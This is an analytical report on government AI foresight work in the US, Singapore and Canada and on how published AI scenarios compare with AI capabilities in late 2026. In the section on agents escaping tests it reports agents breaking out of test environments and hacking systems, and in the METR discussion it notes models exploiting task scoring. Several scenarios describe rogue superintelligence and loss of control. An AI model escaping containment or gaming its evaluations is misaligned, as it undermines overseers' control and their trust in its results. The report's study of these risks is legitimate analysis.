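Congress also has some foresight capacity. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, set up a Center for Strategic Foresight in 2018. A Director of National Intelligence can't close it, because it is part of the legislative branch. GAO's AI strategy, published in August, lists "strategic foresight and horizon scanning capabilities" among the agency's strengths, but the strategy is about how GAO itself will use AI (GAO, 2026). A separate framework, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), helps analysts compare American AI with that of other countries or track it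 over time, and then identify policy options. It could help them monitor which future is arriving, but it doesn't provide a set of possible futures.

In March 2026, seven months after the closure, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, called for "hubs of strategic AI foresight" in government. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* proposes two existing bodies for this role, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the State Department's Bureau of Emerging Threats. It recommends that Congress give them more money and protect their missions from political turnover, a protection the Strategic Futures Group lacked. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation mostly tests existing AI models, though, so it would need different staff to write about AI in 2035.

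The Director of National Intelligence now has a bigger role in AI policy than when the group closed. On 4 October 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" after meeting the heads of the largest American AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). The force is supposed to carry out an agreement between the White House and six leading developers. Jay Clayton, who now has Gabbard's old job, may let the industry create its own body to set safety and security standards, according to Daws's *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (2026). How much self-regulation is safe depends heavily on how capable AI becomes over the next few years, and Clayton no longer has a team whose job is to write about that. He could ask the National Intelligence Council to form one.

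## How do Singapore and Canada use AI foresight?

Singapore and Canada have kept their foresight units, and both do some foresight work close to the head of government. Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures is part of the Prime Minister's Office. In Canada, the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a workshop on AI and national security in 2025. Policy Horizons Canada, the main federal foresight body, has published its own AI scenarios.

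### From the defence ministry to the Prime Minister's Office

Singapore's Ministry of Defence started thinking systematically about the future in the late 1980s. The Centre for Strategic Futures' *Foresight*, a tenth-anniversary review from 2019, traces what came next:

- **1995:** The government set up a Scenario Planning Office in the Public Service Division, and scenario planning spread across the civil service.
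- **2003:** The office became the Strategic Policy Office, because its staff were now also turning scenarios into strategy.
- **2009:** The government created the Centre for Strategic Futures to try out new methods, look for "black swans" (rare surprises with large effects) and prepare contingency plans, free of day-to-day duties.
- **2015:** The centre moved to the Strategy Group in the Prime Minister's Office.

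The last move gave the centre a place in the whole government's planning cycle. Timing matters a lot in foresight work, because a paper on AI and office jobs is far more useful to a labour ministry while it is writing its ten-year plan than just after it has finished.

The centre's broadest tool is the national scenarios exercise, which looks at the country's future as a whole. The round that ended in 2016 raised concerns about the changing global order and shaped a 2017 conference on identity. Between exercises, staff look for early signs of change through a process called Emerging Strategic Issues. They discuss these signs with the agencies concerned and pick the most important for deeper research. They present some of the signs as invented objects from the future, with names such as "Bespoke Beloved" and "Heat-Proofed Troops".

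Every three to five years the centre also compiles a set of driving forces, the main changes it expects to shape the next 20 years. Planners can build scenarios from these. The imaginary labour department could combine the spread of AI, workers' falling bargaining power and limits on energy, then ask what happens to payroll clerks if all three intensify, or if expensive energy slows AI down.

### What Singapore's driving forces say about AI

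The centre began a series of discussions on the ethics and governance of AI in 2016. In 2018 it held an international workshop on AI and risk with two research centres at the University of Cambridge, and published the main points in the 2019 review.

In 2021 the Centre for Strategic Futures identified 17 driving forces for 2040 and drew five themes from them. AI appears in several of the themes but isn't one itself. In discussing how physical and digital life are merging, the centre imagines people forming personal relationships with AI characters and arguing over whether an AI can be a person. It also worries about the power of large technology companies, and about new technology that enriches investors and highly skilled workers while other people lose their jobs.

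The most interesting figure is about computing power. The centre reports that the computing needed to train large AI models grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and that by 2018 it was doubling every 3.4 months. A 300,000-fold increase is about 18 doublings, so the two numbers fit together:

18 × 3.4 months ≈ 61 months, or about five years

The centre used this growth in computing power to warn about AI's energy use and carbon emissions. In Britain, Matt Clifford later used the same kind of growth to argue that AI could become far more capable. The centre knew about the trend in 2021 but didn't ask what the extra computing power might enable AI to do.

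The driving forces therefore contain no capability trajectories, so readers can't tell from them whether AI in 2040 might do an hour of a clerk's work or all of it. The US National Intelligence Council's report on 2040 has the same gap. It was also published in 2021, before ChatGPT made the question seem urgent. A ministry using the driving forces to test an AI policy today would have to add a range of capabilities, perhaps from the British or OECD scenarios.

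### Has the Singaporean work changed decisions?

In the 2019 review, Lee Hsien Loong, then prime minister, credits the foresight of Singapore's leaders for major projects such as moving the airport to Changi, reclaiming land and securing the water supply. These projects show that Singapore plans for the long term, but they aren't good evidence that its foresight units are effective. Changi Airport opened in 1981, several years before the defence ministry's first futures work.

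The centre's summary of its activities in 2017 and 2018 covers conferences, research papers, roundtables and training courses. It says that insights from discussions about future working arrangements and gene editing eventually reached policy officials. This is the first of the four levels of use, in which officials read or hear about the work. The summary doesn't name any decision that changed as a result.

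The work may still have influenced many decisions, because ministers could use one of the centre's internal papers in a national AI strategy or an economic review without naming it.

The same review includes an example of how a government can make a mistake when it acts quickly on a view of the future. Peter Ho, a former head of the civil service, writes that officials in the 1960s feared Singapore's population would grow from 1.8 million to an unmanageable five million by 2000. In 1972 the government launched a "Stop at Two" campaign. Within three years the birth rate fell from 23.1 to 17.7 per thousand people, below the target of 18. Rising incomes and better education for women would probably have lowered the birth rate anyway, and Ho calls the result an unintended overcorrection.

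Officials had planned around one expected future, which is the mistake scenarios are supposed to prevent. Ho concludes that governments should run pilots and be willing to reverse course. This applies to AI too, because a government certain that clerks' jobs will vanish could close training courses it later needs.

### A day of AI futures in Ottawa

Canada's most ambitious AI scenarios came from a one-day workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. The Privy Council Office organised it with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from AI companies. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Staff from Policy Horizons led two of the discussion groups.

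Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, published the results in 2026. Duncan Cass-Beggs had previously headed strategic foresight at the OECD. The two built the scenarios from three critical uncertainties: how fast AI improves, whether people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier. They allowed five capability trajectories, two levels of control and three patterns of competition, which gives 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 combinations. They chose five scenarios for 2030:

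| Scenario | What AI can do | Who controls it | Main danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Stall | Slightly more than in 2026 | Users, with many companies supplying it | Criminals and terrorists misuse it |
| Precarious Precipice | Expert tasks lasting hours or days, in well-defined fields | Mostly users, with many companies supplying it | Economic upheaval, and people slowly losing their say in decisions |
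| Hypercompetition | Superintelligence | Two or more rival companies or states | War |
| Hyperpower | Superintelligence | One company or state | Permanent tyranny |
| Rogue ASI | Superintelligence | Nobody | Human extinction |

The organisers split Hypercompetition into rival companies and rival states, and Hyperpower into American and Chinese control. Participants therefore discussed seven versions of the scenarios, five of them about superintelligence. Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose extreme scenarios because governments tend to neglect them. They argue that even a 5% chance of human-level AI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible not to plan.

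The AI Stall group concluded that the spread of existing AI would be enough to transform national security. The Rogue ASI group considered destroying the world's electronics with electromagnetic pulses, but recognised that this would cause mass starvation. One of its members compared preparing for superintelligence to building wheelchair ramps, which also help people with prams. Backup records and stronger cyber defences would likewise help in many other emergencies.

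In the Hyperpower discussion with the US in control, participants argued about whether superintelligence would solve the world's problems, and identified nuclear war as the main risk. They found no benefits in the version with China in control. The second group regarded the US as an ally whose values would reduce the danger. When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed, some suggested that Canada should hope "to be on their good side when they develop ASI".

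This is a weak plan for a country that won't control the leading AI. The scenario was useful because it exposed the weakness, but the group seems to have moved on without asking what Canada could offer or withhold. A group with different assumptions about the US might have spent the whole session on that question.

### The gap in the middle

The Canadian scenarios jump from AI that can do a few days' work to AI that far exceeds all of humanity. Cass-Beggs and da Mota assume that the fast progress of 2022 to 2026 continues in Precarious Precipice, but the task lengths in that scenario match the OECD's Progress Slows class. No Canadian scenario covers the month-long tasks that AI can do in the OECD and British scenarios where progress continues.

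Cass-Beggs and da Mota also left out human-level AI because they think it would be short-lived. Once developers had one system as good as a human expert, they could run many copies at high speed, and superintelligence would soon follow. This may be right, but the copies would need chips and electricity, and some research depends on slow physical experiments. If these limits held AI at roughly human level for even three years, governments would face mass unemployment and new weapons without any superintelligence. Security officials should have at least one scenario in which AI stays at that level for several years.

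All the scenarios short of superintelligence also assume that people can mostly control AI, because control seems easier when systems are less capable. Precarious Precipice mentions agents escaping control, but its story isn't built around that. This already looks like a serious omission. The British Open Frontier scenario has rogue AI at the lowest capability score, and the European Commission now lists rogue agents among the threats Europe faces.

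Cass-Beggs and da Mota are unusually open about which of their scenarios they doubt. They call a five-year stall "highly unrealistic" and say the same about people controlling superintelligence by 2030. That rules out three of the five scenarios and leaves Precarious Precipice, in which AI stops short of human level, and Rogue ASI, in which it destroys us. Participants' most radical recommendation is that nobody should build human-level AI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable. This follows naturally from the two remaining scenarios, but it would be less obvious if the set included one with several years of manageable human-level AI.

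The advice on timing has a similar problem. The report divides policies into "no regrets" actions, which help in most scenarios, and "necessary bets", which guard against the worst outcome in a particular scenario. Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest starting on both now because the stakes are high and the costs "relatively modest". But the bets include removing regulatory barriers to rapid AI adoption and, if needed, setting international limits on how much of society AI automates. A government could prepare for both of these bets but couldn't fully carry out both.

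### Everyday life with AI in 2035

Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2025) sets out ten insights about how AI might develop and how people might use it. They include AI models small enough to run on phones, the collapse of the advertising that pays for free websites, and distrust that keeps people from using AI. Some of the report's evidence was already old when it came out in February 2025. For instance, it treats GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, as the most powerful general-purpose AI.

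A later insight from Policy Horizons Canada, *AI agents could act as a personal assistant with minimal guidance* (2025), starts with voice assistants, which people mostly asked about the weather. It then describes agents that could book restaurants, answer routine emails and perhaps run a whole business while the owner collects the profits. It also describes an agent that orders bandages when it should have called an ambulance. In another insight, on reliability, Policy Horizons Canada (2025) warns that AI's errors could become harder to notice as its reasoning improves, because a well-reasoned argument can start from a false premise.

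Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2026) turns 20 of these insights into four scenarios, with illustrations set around 2035:

- **AI everywhere all at once:** AI watches and makes decisions about people almost everywhere, and privacy is hard to find.
- **Wired for connection:** People let AI agents manage their friendships and love lives, and some prefer AI partners.
- **Algorithms in the shadows:** Institutions rush to use unreliable AI, and people who suffer harm can't find out who is responsible.
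- **Automation's ripples and riptides:** AI changes most jobs without fully automating them, and some employers have to rehire people they laid off.

An official drafting a privacy law would probably learn more from these comics than from a story about superintelligence. In one, a rental system rejects a woman with excellent credit, apparently because her brother visits at night to look after her son. In another, a family asks its AI for a pizza coupon, and the AI trades their biometric data for one.

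The fourth scenario also raises a problem with the labour department's plan to retrain payroll clerks for care or building work. The plan assumes that the clerks' old jobs are gone for good, an assumption the department could easily overlook. If an AI system fails and employers want the clerks back two years later, the department may have paid to move them out of jobs that still exist. It could offer short courses first, or help clerks keep their old qualifications up to date.

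Policy Horizons' four scenarios could all happen in the same country at once, so they aren't real alternatives. Policy Horizons doesn't vary AI's abilities systematically or describe how the world gets from 2026 to 2035. Officials can use the scenarios to look for side effects, but not to compare how a policy would work under slow and fast AI progress.

The two Canadian exercises also describe very different levels of danger. In the Policy Horizons report, a park sign from the future warns hikers not to trust AI's advice about bears. In the workshop report, superintelligence may have wiped out humanity by 2030. Both are legitimate subjects for foresight, but a department that read only one report would prepare very differently depending on which one it read. Policy Horizons could link the two exercises by adding a capability trajectory to each of its scenarios, or by writing a scenario in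 which AI is reliable and far more capable than people.

### Did the scenarios reach Canada's AI strategy?

The Government of Canada published its new AI strategy, *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, in June 2026, more than a year after the workshop. In his opening message, AI minister Evan Solomon credits a 28-member task force and more than 11,000 submissions from a public consultation. He doesn't mention Policy Horizons or the workshop.

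Some of the strategy's content overlaps with their work. It treats trust as a condition for adopting AI, as Policy Horizons had in 2025. The workshop participants had called for more monitoring, and the strategy provides $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute to track new risks and test models. But the overlap may have other causes, since surveys had already shown that Canadians distrust AI and the institute dates from 2024. The participants also wanted agreed thresholds that would trigger a response, and the strategy's safety chapter has none.

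The strategy's main target would be worth stress-testing. The government wants 60% of businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12%. In the "AI Stall" scenario, this looks sensible because most of the benefits come from spreading existing tools. In "Algorithms in the shadows", Canada could hit the target because firms had rushed to install systems that don't work. A second target, such as one for the share of AI systems that pass an independent check, would help show whether the systems work.

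The introduction to the August issue of Policy Forum Politique (2026), a Canadian series on national security, calls the strategy silent on security and military matters. That is an overstatement, since the government promises to work with AI companies against cyber and national security threats and to favour some technologies with military uses. According to a contribution to the same issue, the Ottawa exercise concluded that governments must prepare now for human-level or superhuman AI within five years.

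This is a citation, the second level of use, but it is not very independent because da Mota is one of the issue's four contributors. It also overstates how official the conclusion is. The workshop report gives its authors' opinions, which the participants and the Privy Council Office do not necessarily share. The workshop reaches the third level because officials used the scenarios in an exercise. Participants said such a mix of people had never discussed the subject together before, and they hoped the discussion would continue. The report mentions no second workshop or government response.

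### What closeness gains, and what it hides

The three Canadian and Singaporean efforts have different links to the top of government:

| | Centre for Strategic Futures | Ottawa workshop | Policy Horizons Canada |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Link to the top | Part of the Prime Minister's Office | The Privy Council Office co-hosted it | A steering committee of deputy ministers guides it |
| Publication | Driving forces for 2040 | Five scenarios for 2030 | Four scenarios, set around 2035 |
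| Most capable AI described | No level given | Superintelligence | Personal agents and humanoid robots |

A unit close to ministers can find out what they are about to decide and get a paper to them in time. It can also use secret information and raise subjects that would cause trouble in public. For example, a Canadian minister could hardly make the remark about staying on America's good side at a press conference, but an official may need to hear it before anyone can think of a better plan.

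Closeness doesn't guarantee influence, though, and it gives a unit little protection if political leaders dislike what it writes, as the closure of the American group showed. Outsiders also can't tell whether ministers rely on a unit or ignore it, because it would publish the same positive summaries of conferences and courses either way.

In May 2023, intelligence analysts compiled the Canadian Privy Council Office's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Inventory* (2023) and marked it for official use only. They warned of "unexpected and unintended leaps in capability" that could take the government by surprise. The document is public because it became an exhibit in an inquiry into foreign interference. Without that inquiry, an outsider might reasonably have assumed that the office started thinking about sudden jumps in AI capability at the 2025 workshop.

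Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. Anyone can point out that the Ottawa scenarios skip human-level AI, because CIGI published them. If the Privy Council Office has internal scenarios with the same gap, only a few officials could notice it, and they may share the assumption that caused it.

Both countries have been fairly open about AI risk when working with outside partners, Canada with CIGI and Singapore with the Cambridge centres. The partner can publish the arguments while the officials stay anonymous. It can probably also go further than a government would under its own name, which may be one reason extinction appears in the CIGI report but not in the Policy Horizons one. Official authorship doesn't rule it out, though, as the British Take-Off scenario shows.

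These partnerships don't show what officials did afterwards. Singapore and Canada could publish their internal AI papers after two or three years, with names and secrets removed and a short note on any decision that followed. AI changes so quickly that papers of that age would probably reveal little that was still sensitive, and readers could compare the expectations in them with what had happened since.

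## How do the scenarios compare with what AI can do in December 2026?

The published scenarios have no probabilities attached, so a set can be proved wrong only if it leaves out what actually happens. The British and OECD sets can't be finally judged until 2030.

A single scenario can be ruled out before 2030. AI rarely loses an ability it has gained, because developers keep the models they train and anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight one. If today's systems already surpass what a scenario describes for 2030, that scenario can't come true as written. The remaining scenarios may still cover what happens, but they span a narrower range. A department that keeps testing plans against the ruled-out scenario may be falsely reassured. The labour department's fixed ten-year software course, for example, did well only where AI changed little.

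### Three low ends

The mildest AI futures in the two British sets and the OECD paper have all lost something:

| Low end for 2030 | Already passed | Still open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Disappoints (UK, 2023) | Weak reasoning, trouble with multi-step tasks, an investment bust in 2025 | Factual errors, patchy use by businesses |
| Progress Stalls (OECD, February 2026) | Software tasks of about 4 hours, difficulty with new mathematical problems | Driving, robots, social skills |
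| Slow trajectory (UK, June 2026) | No breakthroughs of its own, at least in mathematics | Open-ended work, learning on the job, robots |

The AI Disappoints scenario was out of date within about two years. GO-Science had imagined systems that struggled with complex reasoning, but in 2025 AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The scenario's investment bust didn't happen either. According to GO-Science, outside funding for AI companies rose by more than 200% that year. A crash could still happen, but AI would already be much better than the scenario assumed.

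The OECD's low end didn't last even that long, because AI had passed the four-hour software tasks of Progress Stalls by the month of publication. The top of the OECD range was too low in the short run as well. Hobbs and colleagues started all their software projections from a 137-minute horizon in October 2025, and even the fastest begins with a doubling that takes seven months. By February 2026 it gives:

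137 minutes × 2^(4/7) ≈ 203 minutes, or about 3.4 hours

METR's estimate for that month was 12 hours, with a lower bound of 5.3. On the OECD's fastest path, AI would not have reached 12 hours until about January 2027. This early miss suggests that the paper's starting point was out of date and that its "continues" figures are lower than the trend now implies. It doesn't make any of the scenarios wrong, because the paper offered these projections as illustrations for 2030.

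Progress Stalls has held up better outside software. Its figure for driving is about three hours without human help, up from 93 minutes in the 2025 data. That horizon was doubling every 20 months, so AI wouldn't reach three hours until mid-2027 even if the trend continued. For using a computer by looking at the screen, the figure is three minutes. METR's January note put such horizons at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, which would mean 7 to 18 minutes in February. AI has probably passed the scenario's figure here too, but an assistant that completes 15-minute computer tasks only half the time is of little use to a payroll office.

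### A breakthrough without human help

The Government Office for Science set the bottom of its capability axis much higher. In its report of 15 June 2026, a score of 1 means that AI in 2030 supports scientific discoveries but "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs". On 16 October, an internal Claude model found, with no human input, the core of an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026).

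The hypothesis concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. Suppose a payroll office has n optional payments and a long list of rules, each mentioning three of them, such as "make payment A, or make payment B, or don't make payment C". The puzzle is to find out whether any set of decisions satisfies every rule. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. Cleverer methods were faster, but the hypothesis said that none could avoid taking at least

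2^(δn) steps

in the worst case, for some fixed δ above zero. In other words, adding a certain number of payments would always double the work. In the new algorithm, the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, so the number of extra payments needed to double the work keeps rising.

Many results in computer science had assumed the hypothesis was true. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI's AI separately refuted it with a machine-checked proof, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. This was a breakthrough by ordinary standards, and a model supplied the central idea.

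As written, part of the UK's minimum failed four months after publication. The team may have been thinking of laboratory science, where nobody can check an idea without running an experiment. That reading has some support, since the report repeatedly separates "verifiable domains", in which a computer can mark the answer, from the rest. But the team's lists of abilities count against it. In the slow trajectory, AI outperforms experts in software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation, and mathematics joins the list only in the middle trajectory. On that measure, AI in late 2026 already has one of the abilities that the team used to mark continued progress up to 2030.

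None of this rules out slow AI progress. The refutation answered a famous question, but it doesn't show that AI can decide which questions are worth asking or design a good drug trial. The simplest fix would be to change the minimum so that AI makes breakthroughs where a computer can check them, but rarely elsewhere. Most of the Slow Burn story, including the legal worries, the public hostility and the market correction, would still be plausible.

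### When does AI reach a month-long task?

In the UK's middle trajectory, AI completes tasks that take a skilled person a month or longer. The British report's figures imply that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every three months, but the doubling time stated in its text is seven months.

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour year. Starting from 12 hours, the number of doublings needed is:

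log₂(167 ÷ 12) ≈ 3.8

The rate that fits the recent data best is probably between the report's two. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's own fit for the period since 2023 as a doubling about every 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158. The table applies all three rates. For 80% success, it assumes a horizon five times shorter, in the middle of the range METR's researchers found:

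| Doubling time | Projected 50% horizon, December 2026 | Month-long task at 50% success | Month-long task at 80% success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | About 120 hours | January 2027 | August 2027 |
| 129 days | About 60 hours | June 2027 | April 2028 |
| 7 months | About 32 hours | April 2028 | September 2029 |

All of these dates fall before 2030. The starting figure is very uncertain, but this has a limited effect on the dates. AI would reach month-long tasks at 50% success by January 2029 even at the slowest rate and starting from 5.3 hours, the bottom of METR's interval. Combining the lowest starting figure, the slowest rate and the stricter standard pushes the date to May 2030.

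The three-month rate is the most doubtful, because it depends on only two points and the earlier one, 4 minutes in March 2024, may exaggerate the speed-up. Fithian found that the step from 3 minutes to 30 is easy, so a model at 4 minutes could reach 30 with only a modest improvement, which the report's calculation counts as almost three doublings. Starting instead from OpenAI's o3, which had a horizon of about 110 minutes in April 2025, avoids that easy stretch and gives 2.7 doublings in ten months, or one every 3.7 months, though the comparison is rough because METR revised its tests in between. The recent speed-up therefore seems mostly real, and a doubling time of seven months looks too slow for planning.

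METR treats the time people take on each task as known, although some tasks have few or no successful human attempts. At the end of November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At one doubling every 129 days, that would move the date for a month-long task by about five months. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which might also change the doubling time.

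The December figures are projections, not measurements. METR (2026) doubled the number of long tasks in its January revision, but only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. As of October, Metavert found no published time horizons for several newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It also reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours because the AI had exploited the scoring instead of doing the job. However, the November update by Kinniment and colleagues finds that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

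If the projections are roughly right, AI has nearly reached the level on software tasks that the UK's slow trajectory gives for 2030, which is completing tasks of several days. The projected 32 to 120 hours at 50% success is already 4 to 15 working days. At 80% success, it would be one to three. The OECD's Progress Slows class gives two 24-hour days, or 48 hours of work, for 2030. AI passed that in October 2026 if task length doubles every 129 days, or will pass it in April 2027 if it doubles every seven months.

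### Work that a computer can't mark

Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and had people judge the results by hand (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

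This closely resembles the UK's slow trajectory, in which AI struggles with original ideas and open-ended tasks. The test is small, an average above 80% is close to useful, and two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. But Epoch's employees do the sort of digital work that AI should handle well, and AI never met their standard. This is good evidence against the claim that AI can already replace a typical remote worker.

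METR reported the same weakness in its update. According to Newsroom America, models failed to design useful evaluations and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam compared OpenAI's own figures for task length at 80% success with extrapolations from METR's chart, and found that OpenAI's figures grew much more slowly between June and October.

These results are consistent with the refutation in October if AI improves fastest where a computer can mark its work, because developers can then train it on huge numbers of attempts. The OECD paper includes this possibility in a variant of Progress Stalls called AI as a Narrow Tool, in which AI gets better at coding and mathematics but the skill doesn't spread. The real system already exceeds the variant's low scores, but the variant's uneven pattern may prove to be a better guide than any of the main classes. The UK's single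 capability score can't express such an uneven result, which in late 2026 would be something like 3 for mathematics and 1 for judgement.

Robotics remains the weakest area. In the UK's slow trajectory, robots do repetitive jobs in controlled places such as factories, and in the OECD's two lower classes their scores don't change between 2025 and 2030. The Government Office for Science writes that companies are deploying humanoid robots "broadly", but it expects ordinary fixed and mobile machines to dominate in the near term. Part of the OECD's evidence came from a simulated robotic arm that could manage jobs of less than two minutes. The mathematical results are little evidence of whether a robot can help an elderly person out of bed. If the labour department retrains its clerks for care work, that part of the plan still looks sound.

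### Capable AI that many firms barely use

Businesses use AI far less than its abilities might suggest. The British report found that about one in four UK firms used AI in 2026, and that fewer than a third of the employees at those firms did. If all firms were the same size, at most about one worker in 12 would be using AI. The true share is higher because large firms are more likely to use it.

American figures are similar. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), but the share exceeds 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 16% of US employees use AI at work daily and 53% use it at least a few times a year. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the share of companies reporting any effect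 of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%.

All this is close to the bottom of the UK's adoption axis, where a score of 1 means that people use AI regularly, but more for some tasks and sectors than others, and with tight limits on what it may do alone. Capability, by contrast, has begun to move above its minimum. None of the UK scenarios combines highly capable AI with low adoption, but the country could end up there if both trends continue. For example, AI would be able to run a company's payroll, but most companies would still employ people to do it.

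That is the most likely way for the 2026 scenarios to fail, though it is far from certain. Firms usually take years to reorganise around a new technology, and the scenarios have four years left to run. UK businesses' use of AI has more than doubled since late 2023. Individuals have adopted it much faster, with ChatGPT growing from roughly 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025. Business adoption is low in 2026 but may rise abruptly once AI is reliable enough for firms to stop checking its work.

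### How far behind are open-weight models?

The scenarios also depend on how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones. The Government Office for Science, citing Epoch AI, puts the current gap at around three months. The gap grows to about 18 months in the Transformation Economy scenario and narrows significantly in Open Frontier.

A lag in months is hard to interpret without a rate of progress. Suppose the best closed model can finish a 167-hour task, and the length of task that models can finish doubles every 129 days. A model three months behind could finish a task of about 102 hours, and one 18 months behind a task of about 9 hours. That difference would matter to a bank planning its defences against fraud. If progress slowed to one doubling every two years, the model 18 months behind could still finish a task of about 99 hours.

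Transformation Economy therefore assumes a much longer lag behind closed models than today's, which could happen if Chinese developers ran short of chips or stopped publishing their models. The scenario's own explanation, that only two American companies can afford the largest training runs, is weaker because the lag has been only three months so far despite high costs. An 18-month lag remains possible for 2030, but a department shouldn't count on having that long to prepare after each new closed model appears.

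### Agents that escape from tests

GO-Science's 2023 scenarios included agents that hijack other people's computers only in a future with the highest capability score. In the Ottawa workshop's scenarios, people could mostly control any AI short of superintelligence. But by late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Reuters (December 2026), citing a Bloomberg report, says the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of the two companies.

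OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company says it now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

Loss of control can no longer be treated as a problem only for much more advanced AI. The 2026 British scenarios came closer to events with the rogue systems in Open Frontier, but there the trouble comes from cheap, widely available models run by many operators. The 2026 incidents began during tests at two leading developers of closed models and were much less serious.

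They don't show which scenario is coming, either. In Take-Off, officials dismiss a leaked memo about a system trying to escape. In Augmented Growth, dangerous incidents push developers and governments into serious safety work, and AI becomes fairly secure. OpenAI's pause looks more like Augmented Growth, but one company's response over a few weeks is weak evidence. A better test would be whether developers keep such restrictions once a competitor gets ahead.

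### Could AI pass the top of the range?

The UK's middle and fast trajectories differ mainly in whether AI's work on AI research brings diminishing returns or accelerating progress.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence so far. METR's researchers, who had unusual access to the company, estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone speeds up progress about 1.7 times, which matches:

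2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

In his summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) adds that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns. This counts against the middle trajectory, which relies on them. But a doubled pace is compatible with all three trajectories, since even in the slow one AI accelerates research without fully automating it.

The evidence is also hard to check. Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. The evidence also concerns one company over roughly a year. Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*,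 thinks Anthropic has already met that threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted version.

Lifland and colleagues now expect that in 2027 AI will be good enough that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers. In August, the one who expected this soonest gave it only an even chance of happening before 2029. Their new forecast may well be too early. Running experiments faster doesn't help research much unless they are the right experiments, and choosing those takes the kind of judgement that Epoch and METR found lacking in current models.

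If they are right, the British scenarios have a problem at the high end of AI capability as well as the low end. In Take-Off, AI starts to outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks in 2029, and the scenario ends a year later with AI still only moderately better than people in many fields. A start in 2027 would leave three years of accelerating progress before 2030, and none of the five UK scenarios describes where that could lead. The OECD has a short variant on superintelligence and the Ottawa workshop wrote three scenarios about it, so a British department could borrow one of these.

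## Do scenarios improve decisions, and would probabilities help?

Scenarios can be worth writing even if their ranges turn out too narrow, provided they help officials make better decisions. Since the early 1990s, researchers have been testing, mostly on students, whether scenarios improve decisions.

Scenarios are hard to judge by results, because a good decision can turn out badly for reasons nobody controls. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) mentions a field study in which firms that used scenarios grew faster and made more profit. But successful firms may simply have more time and money for scenarios. Most experiments therefore test whether scenarios change what people think and choose.

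### Do scenarios make people less sure of themselves?

People tend to be too confident about the future. According to *Unpacking the Future*, when people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the right answer, it contains it only about 50–60% of the time. An overconfident official might plan for AI that does between 10% and 20% of a clerk's work by 2030, and never consider that it could do 60%.

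The best-known evidence that scenarios help comes from *Multiple scenario development* (1993), by the management scholar Paul Schoemaker. In two experiments, business students forecast things such as profit margins and market share, and gave a confidence range for each forecast. After working with scenarios, they gave wider ranges. Two more experiments tested whether people's beliefs were consistent with one another.

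Schoemaker's explanation was that scenarios use one bias to counteract another. The chance that two things both happen can never be greater than the chance that one of them does:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

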